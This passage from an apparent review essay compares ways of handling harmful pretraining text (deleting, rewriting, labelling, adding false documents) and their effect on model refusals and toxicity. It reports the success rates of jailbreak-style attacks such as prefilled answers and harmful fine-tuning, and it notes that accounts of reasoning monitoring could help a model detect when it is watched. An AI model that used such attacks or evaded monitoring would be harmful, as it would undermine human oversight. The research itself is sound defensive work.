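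Refusal based on unfamiliarity could also fail when a request uses everyday words. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that a cold is a lack of heat, "usually below 10°C", because it had learned the word "cold" in the sense of temperature. A request that described a dangerous process in ordinary language might get past the model's refusals in the same way. The answer would probably be just as useless, but filtered models can still use information in a document they are given, so a user could remove that protection by supplying the missing facts.

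### Harmful and harmless requests about the same subject

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their health effects, where a model has to make this finer distinction. Asking what a drug does is harmless, even if the answer is heart failure, because a patient may need to know about side effects. Asking which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful, because the answer tells someone how to hurt another person.

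The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world. One filter removed every statement that started from a harmful effect and named its cause. A stricter filter removed every mention of a harmful effect, including side effects. All the models then learned to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones.

Every model refused direct harmful requests, including the one whose pretraining data never mentioned a harmful effect. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to encounter a harm in pretraining to refuse it. But the task was easier than real life, because the researchers generated the questions from templates, so harmful ones followed recognisable patterns, and post-training included examples of them. The most strictly filtered model may also have refused questions because they were unfamiliar, since it had never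 read about harmful effects before it learned to refuse questions about them.

The two filters differed much more when the researchers attacked the models. With the milder filter, 30.6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer, and 43.2% succeeded after further training on harmless data. Although the model had never read which drugs cause a given harm, it had apparently worked this out by reversing what it had read about side effects. The stricter filter reduced both figures to almost zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. It worked because the model no longer knew the answers, not because the model had become better at spotting harmful questions. The stricter filter would remove too much for a model that has to warn patients about side effects.

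The same researchers found evidence from real text that a model learns less from exposure alone than from exposure with an explanation. They pretrained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same educational web pages, but for one model they added a label after each short passage marking it as safe or unsafe. Both models later learned from similar labels in post-training. The model that also had labels in pretraining caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other.

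Precision fell slightly, from 97.8% to 94.9%. For every 1,000 unsafe responses, the labels in pretraining would reduce the number missed from about 197 to 88 and raise false alarms from about 18 to 49. Both models were trained on the same underlying pages, so the difference can't come from how much harmful text a filter left in. The model without pretraining labels also improved quickly with size, so larger models may depend less on those labels to learn what counts as harmful.

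Two findings from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* suggest that training only on safe text has some drawbacks. The study compared models that received rewritten harmful text and refusals from the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or not at all. The earlier models received this material, the more cleanly a probe could separate safe web pages from unsafe ones, though the improvement was slight unless the data also contained tags marking harmful content. Models that received it early also complied with slightly more harmless requests despite having seen more refusals, which makes sense if the added text taught them to tell harmful from harmless.

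Unlearning could make it harder for a model to judge which questions within a subject are dangerous, because it often damages harmless knowledge close to its target. A model that no longer knows what a virology term means has little basis for judging whether a question about it is dangerous. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) generated harmless questions containing keywords linked to the removed material and found gaps in what unlearned models could answer, as well as gaps in unrelated subjects. The study measured lost knowledge but not errors in refusal.

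None of these studies filters out different amounts of real text about a dangerous subject and then tests whether the models can refuse dangerous questions about that subject and answer harmless ones. Such a test would need at least three levels of filtering, the same refusal training for every model, and pairs of questions that use similar words but differ in what someone could do with the answer. It should count wrongful refusals and wrongful answers separately, because a model can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other.

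### Propensities and precise knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues offer a broader explanation, which they describe as speculation, for why removal seems to help in some cases and backfire in others. They suggest that models may need exposure to harmful text to resist a bad propensity, such as writing insults or trying to comply with any request. Such behaviour needs no precise information, so a model can pick it up or produce it without having read particular documents. Detailed scientific knowledge, however, comes from a small part of the training data, and a model that has never read that part can't supply it.

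Their test used two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project with similar general ability, one trained on filtered data and one not. The filtered model resisted harmful retraining hardly better than the unfiltered one, and it was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which put examples in the prompt to lead the model towards a harmful answer. Circuit breaking, applied after pretraining, was effective in both models.

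This result fits the hypothesis, but it comes from one pair of small models, and the filter removed many kinds of harm at once. The success of circuit breaking also suggests that developers can repair the weakness later. The other half of the hypothesis, about knowledge, has stronger support from the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance*, but those runs did not measure whether the models would refuse requests. The biology models had no formal instruction tuning, so the experiments give no direct evidence about how well a model filtered for dangerous biology would learn to refuse.

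Refusal may matter less for harms that require precise knowledge. If a model can't explain how to do something dangerous, its willingness to try adds little risk, although a confident wrong answer can also cause harm. The conclusion that removing data or knowledge makes models less safe therefore depends on whether a model that fails to refuse can do what the user asked. A model can write an insult without any special information, so in that case failing to refuse is enough to cause harm.

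Some harms, such as fraud, don't fit either category. Writing a convincing message from a fake bank takes ordinary writing ability, some idea of how banks address their customers, and a willingness to deceive. Even if a filter removed every known scam from the training data, the model could still write a new one from its knowledge of business letters. But getting past one bank's identity checks might require a precise fact that a filter could remove. Manipulation is similar to fraud, because novels, advertising and advice on negotiation all teach persuasion. Removing examples of these harms could leave the model's ability to deceive or persuade almost unchanged, while making it worse at recognising when someone is misusing that ability.

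The side-effects experiment doesn't fit the distinction well either. The dangerous knowledge in it was precise, but the model could derive it from harmless documents and not only from a small set of dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis should therefore apply best to facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training data.

It also makes different predictions from Rathi and Radford's explanation, though both fit the medical results. One test case is a precise method of fraud described in everyday words. If precision is what matters, removing the method from the training data should work well, with little loss of other capabilities. If familiarity is what matters, a filtered model should struggle to recognise requests for the method, because it knows all the words. Hateful slang used only on a few forums would reverse these predictions, because it expresses a propensity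 but in words that a filter could make unfamiliar. Testing both cases could show which explanation is better.

Whether an AI system misbehaves can depend on both its propensities and its knowledge. Tice and colleagues suggest that their model trained on data without discussion of AI probably didn't know about the considerations that arise when an AI system could deceive people. They think it may be best to keep much of that discussion, add context where needed, and filter selectively. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help it work out when someone is watching. A filter could remove those details and keep text about why deception is wrong, though separating the two is difficult when the same article contains both.

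### Leaving recognition to a separate classifier

A developer could accept that the main model recognises harm badly and leave that job to a separate classifier. The classifier can learn from the harmful text that the main model never sees, then block dangerous requests before they reach the model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. Any developer who filters training data with a classifier already has a version of this tool. With such a classifier, the product can refuse requests that the main model does not recognise as harmful, so the first premise of the argument fails.

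The classifier used to filter training data would need changes before it could screen conversations. A developer usually sets it to catch anything close to a dangerous subject, since losing a few harmless documents matters little in a large corpus. In conversations, the same setting would block doctors and students. A useful screening classifier has to separate harmful from harmless requests within the same subject, which filtered models do poorly, and it needs labelled examples of both. Different hate speech classifiers also give different labels to identical sentences, particularly sentences about different demographic groups, so a developer who uses one has to accept its errors.

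Attackers can get around classifiers too. Rathi and Radford point out that attacks that took few resources to find have defeated even systems that screen inputs and outputs or read a model's internal activations. They also cite work in which classifiers that read activations did better than those that saw only the text. Such a classifier still depends on what the main model has learned. The medical probes suggest that it could spot a removed subject, at least in a large model, but the neurology test suggests that it might struggle to tell one part of that subject from another.

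A company that keeps its weights private has much less reason to leave hazardous documents in the training data if it uses a separate classifier. It can filter the main model's training data heavily and update the classifier whenever a new danger appears. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the classifier, so the model itself must either recognise harm or lack the ability to cause it. It will rarely lack the ability to write insults or scams.

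## Does rewriting or labelling harmful text work better than deleting it?

Labelling or rewriting harmful text has usually worked better than deleting it for reducing behaviour such as writing insults. Deletion looks better for removing precise dangerous knowledge, because a rewritten document can still contain the dangerous fact. Labels also work only if whoever runs the model uses them properly, so they give little protection once the weights are public.

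### Putting labels in the training text

A model trained on labelled text learns how likely a piece of text is given its label, whereas an ordinary model learns only how likely the text is. A developer can then use the label for harmless text to request more text of that kind. The model still learns from the harmful text, but associates it with a label that the developer never uses when requesting text.

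*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this method, known as conditional training, on models with 124 million parameters. The researchers used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. For comparison, they trained another model on filtered data, dropping the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training equal.

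The average toxicity score of the models' writing fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Labelling beat filtering on toxicity and on the main measure of general ability, which was how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Filtering did better on one of two other tasks, following style rules for Python code, but it reduced general ability more than labelling did. Labels worked better the earlier in training they were introduced. On the remaining task, avoiding personal information, the model with labels throughout training scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when only the second half had them.

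In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, from the same month, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested plain-English labels on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. One version put a toxicity score before the passage, as in this invented example: "toxicity: 0.1 The council will meet again on Tuesday." The other used a phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled most of the passages that the Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more and many of those below 0.1, leaving about two-thirds of the data unlabelled. Their filter replaced the most toxic 4.1% of passages with harmless ones.

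The table shows average changes from an ordinary model. The toxicity column covers prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For the labelled models, each prompt was preceded by the harmless label.

| Method | Prompts drawing toxic text | Detecting offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing toxic passages | −17% | +2.5% |
| Labelling with scores | −54% | +1.4% |
| Labelling with phrases | −61% | +1.3% |

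Labels reduced toxicity far more than filtering did. The gap was even larger at 8.3 billion parameters, where phrase labels reduced toxicity by 70% and filtering reduced it by 20%. But nearly all the benefit came from putting the label in the prompt. Without it, score labels reduced toxicity by only about 11% and phrase labels by about 7%, less than filtering did. Prabhumoye and colleagues also point out that anyone can use the toxic label to ask for toxic text. A labelled model with public weights is therefore about as toxic as an ordinary one by default, and easier to make more toxic.

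The last column shows that the filtered models detected offensive text at least as well as the labelled ones. This is surprising, because the main argument for labels is that they preserve a model's ability to recognise harm. When the researchers deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8%, although they had removed only 2.5% of documents. Replacing what a filter removes may therefore prevent much of the damage. But this test looks noisy, because at 8.3 billion parameters the filter and the labels each improved detection by more than 11%, a large gain from changing 4% of the data or adding a few words to some of it.

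Both studies used the same classifier to label the training text and to judge the output.

### The parts of Safety Pretraining

Labels leave the harmful text itself unchanged. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues rewrote much of it as well. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then treated them in four ways:

- **Filtering** kept pages scoring 0 as they were.
- **Rephrasing** turned pages scoring 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explained why the subject was sensitive.
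- **Refusals** turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declined a harmful request and gave a reason. The researchers rewrote these dialogues again as short moral lessons.
- **Tags** marked unsafe text with a special warning token, inserted at random in 5% of positions.

A text generation method called SafeBeam uses the tags. The model keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag.

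The researchers added these parts one at a time to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model then had safety training and refused nearly all harmful requests. The first column of results shows how often the models complied with such requests after further training on maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
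| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Adding rephrased pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Adding moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Adding tags | about 8% | not reported |

Training only on the safest pages gave a worse result than training on everything. Adding rephrased pages, refusals and moral lessons more than halved the filtered model's compliance rate without reducing its general ability. Rephrasing lowered compliance by 10 points, refusals by 8.5 and moral lessons by 5, but Maini and colleagues describe the moral lessons as the largest gain. Each figure depends on what the researchers had already added, so a different order might have given different results.

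The filter was much stricter than most developers would use. It kept only pages that scored 0, and a page can score 1 for a mild swear word or a casual mention of alcohol. The researchers also used the higher of two classifiers' scores to catch as much as possible. As a result, the filter removed a great deal of harmless text.

It's unclear how much of the full recipe's benefit comes from understanding harm. The refusal dialogues are examples of the behaviour that the test measures, so adding them to pretraining is partly a way of doing much more safety training. The rephrased pages are better evidence for the value of context, since they contain explanations rather than refusals.

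The tags had a lasting effect only if they were in the pretraining data. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the maths training, nearly four times as many as with tags in pretraining. Even the full recipe did not withstand a deliberate attack. When Li and colleagues, who built the artificial world of drugs and side effects, trained the released model on harmful answers, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or more than 60% with SafeBeam.

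### When the rewritten text should appear

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the researchers trained models on safe pages alone before adding the rewritten text, refusals and tags. The best time to add them depended on how the models generated text.

With ordinary text generation, starting the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining generally gave the safest models, both before and after safety training. After the extra maths training, starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately usually worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But against prompts optimised by an algorithm to break each model, SafeBeam worked much better when the new material started at 20% or 60%.

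When rewritten text is introduced later in training, the model also trains on less of it, so the experiment changed both the amount and the timing. The amount alone can't explain the results, because safety did not rise steadily with it. A developer could reasonably begin with filtered text and add rewritten text early on, but the best time to introduce it for a 1.7-billion-parameter model may not be the best for a larger one.

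### Comparing the methods on the same facts

Li and colleagues compared deletion, rewriting and labelling most directly, in their artificial world. Their rewritten text still stated which drug causes each harm but described the harm as dangerous behaviour. Their labelling method used the filtered data and added a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every short passage, including in the model's own answers. The training text ended after an "unsafe" verdict, which taught the model to stop there too.

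| Method | Attacks that supplied the start of an answer | Attacks after harmless further training |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the dangerous statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting them with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Deleting them and labelling the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting was less safe than deletion. A warning doesn't remove the fact it comes with, so an attacker who bypasses the model's refusal can still get the answer. Labelling worked far better, and the labelled model still answered 75% of harmless questions correctly. Labelling was used in addition to deletion here, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

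The labels' effectiveness depended heavily on the developer's control over the finished model. In the same researchers' experiments on real text, the developer mixed about 30 safety examples into any further training and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Someone who downloads the weights can skip both steps. Without them, the success rate of attacks rose from 0% to 21% after harmless training and from 7% to 80% after training on harmful answers.

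### Rewriting only the toxic words

Rewriting a whole page can lose facts unrelated to the harm. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change as little as possible. In their method, HSPD, a language model rewrites each text while a smaller model, trained on hateful text, helps detect toxic words.

There is no separate step that marks toxic passages in the original. Before the rewriting model chooses each token, the method compares its predictions with those of the toxic model. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two sets of predictions, the strength of the correction is

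$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}.$$

This is zero when the models agree and about 0.41 when $\delta$ is 1. The method then picks out the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model, and lowers their scores:

$$s_i' = s_i - \alpha\,|t_i|,$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the rewriting model's and the toxic model's scores for token $i$. A larger $\alpha$ also means that more tokens are penalised. Finally, the method produces several versions of each text and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

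The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2, on rewritten hate speech. Its toxicity probability (the share of prompts that drew toxic text) fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Their summary gives the starting figure as 0.42, but that is the score of the two best rival methods, not of the untreated model. On a kind of abuse missing from the rewritten data, toxicity probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

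The model's writing became more repetitive (the variety of its word pairs fell by about half), and its MMLU score dropped by one point. Asking the rewriting model to remove the toxicity without the toxic model's help lowered toxicity probability only to 0.48. But with a larger rewriting model, the toxic model made almost no difference, so developers with a good rewriter may not need a toxic model.

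These findings do not show that rewriting harmful text works better than deleting it. Shao and colleagues did not pretrain a model on rewritten text. They also did not compare their method with fine-tuning on ordinary harmless text, which Gehman and colleagues had already found to make GPT-2 less toxic. Finally, they used the same classifier to choose the rewritten versions and to evaluate the results.

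### Adding false information

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether replacing hazardous knowledge with errors helps more than removing it. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the WMDP biology papers. One contained changes that a non-expert would not notice. The other altered the papers radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining.

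Training filtered models on the false documents seemed to make them slightly slower to learn the real material later, but did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. It often raised their scores on the hazardous-knowledge test, even though the documents were meant to be wrong. The researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary helped the models guess answers from clues in the options. They also think that Claude's errors, invented separately for each paper, did not form a consistent false account that a model could believe.

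An earlier experiment at Anthropic implanted false beliefs successfully, so a more coherent set of documents might work. It would still have a serious drawback for honest users, because a model trained on errors would be more likely to give a student a confident wrong answer about a virus, whereas a filtered model may respond that it lacks the information.

### Which harms suit which method

These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between propensities and precise knowledge. Teaching a model when not to write insults works better than deleting insults from its training data. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of their details, so rewriting them safely means deleting those details and keeping the surrounding text. Selective gradient masking may be a better way to learn from such documents, because it puts the dangerous knowledge in weights that can be removed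 later.

Rewriting seems best suited to subjects such as persecution and war, where people need the facts but the original page may present them badly. In *Safety Pretraining*, for example, the rewriting model turned a web gallery of lynching postcards into a parent's conversation with a child about racism. The new version is kinder and explains more, but its published opening leaves out the place and date given in the original, Duluth and 1920. Rewriting may often lose facts like these. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model trained with rephrased pages scored 33.0%, compared with 34.6% for the model trained only on the safest pages and 35.2% for the one trained on everything.

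Private information should be removed, since a model can learn not to reveal phone numbers without memorising real ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes redacting some content instead of always discarding whole documents. Redaction protects the person's privacy and keeps the rest of the page.

### What rewriting and labelling cost

Labelling needs little more computing than filtering, because both involve running a classifier over the whole corpus. As a rule of thumb, a model uses about two calculations per parameter to read or write a token and six to train on one. By that measure, the 600-million-parameter classifier that Li and colleagues used would add about 12% to the computing needed to pretrain their 1.7-billion-parameter model. They suggest labelling only the later part of the corpus to save money.

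Rewriting harmful text takes more computation than deleting it. Maini and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to produce 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. That takes about a quarter as many calculations as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, not counting the calculations needed to read the originals. The proportion falls quickly as the model being trained gets larger. If the same rewriter produced a sixth of the training data for a 100-billion-parameter model, generating that text would add less than 1% to the training computation.

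If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless page, deletion removes the page, rewriting keeps a version with unnecessary warnings, and labelling keeps the page intact but teaches the model that its contents are harmful. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective is biased against marginalised groups, so labels based on its scores could teach a model to avoid mentioning those groups.

Labelling can do more damage than deletion when the classifier misses harmful text, because the classifier may mark that text as safe and the model may then produce it when asked for safe text. Leaving borderline passages unlabelled, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

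Such errors are common in small classifiers. When Maini and colleagues were choosing classifiers, one model flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten as "illegal activity". Another gave a text about a student's motorised sunglasses a score of 4 out of 5 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure. The researchers chose a better combination of classifiers, but it still rated many safe pages as unsafe.
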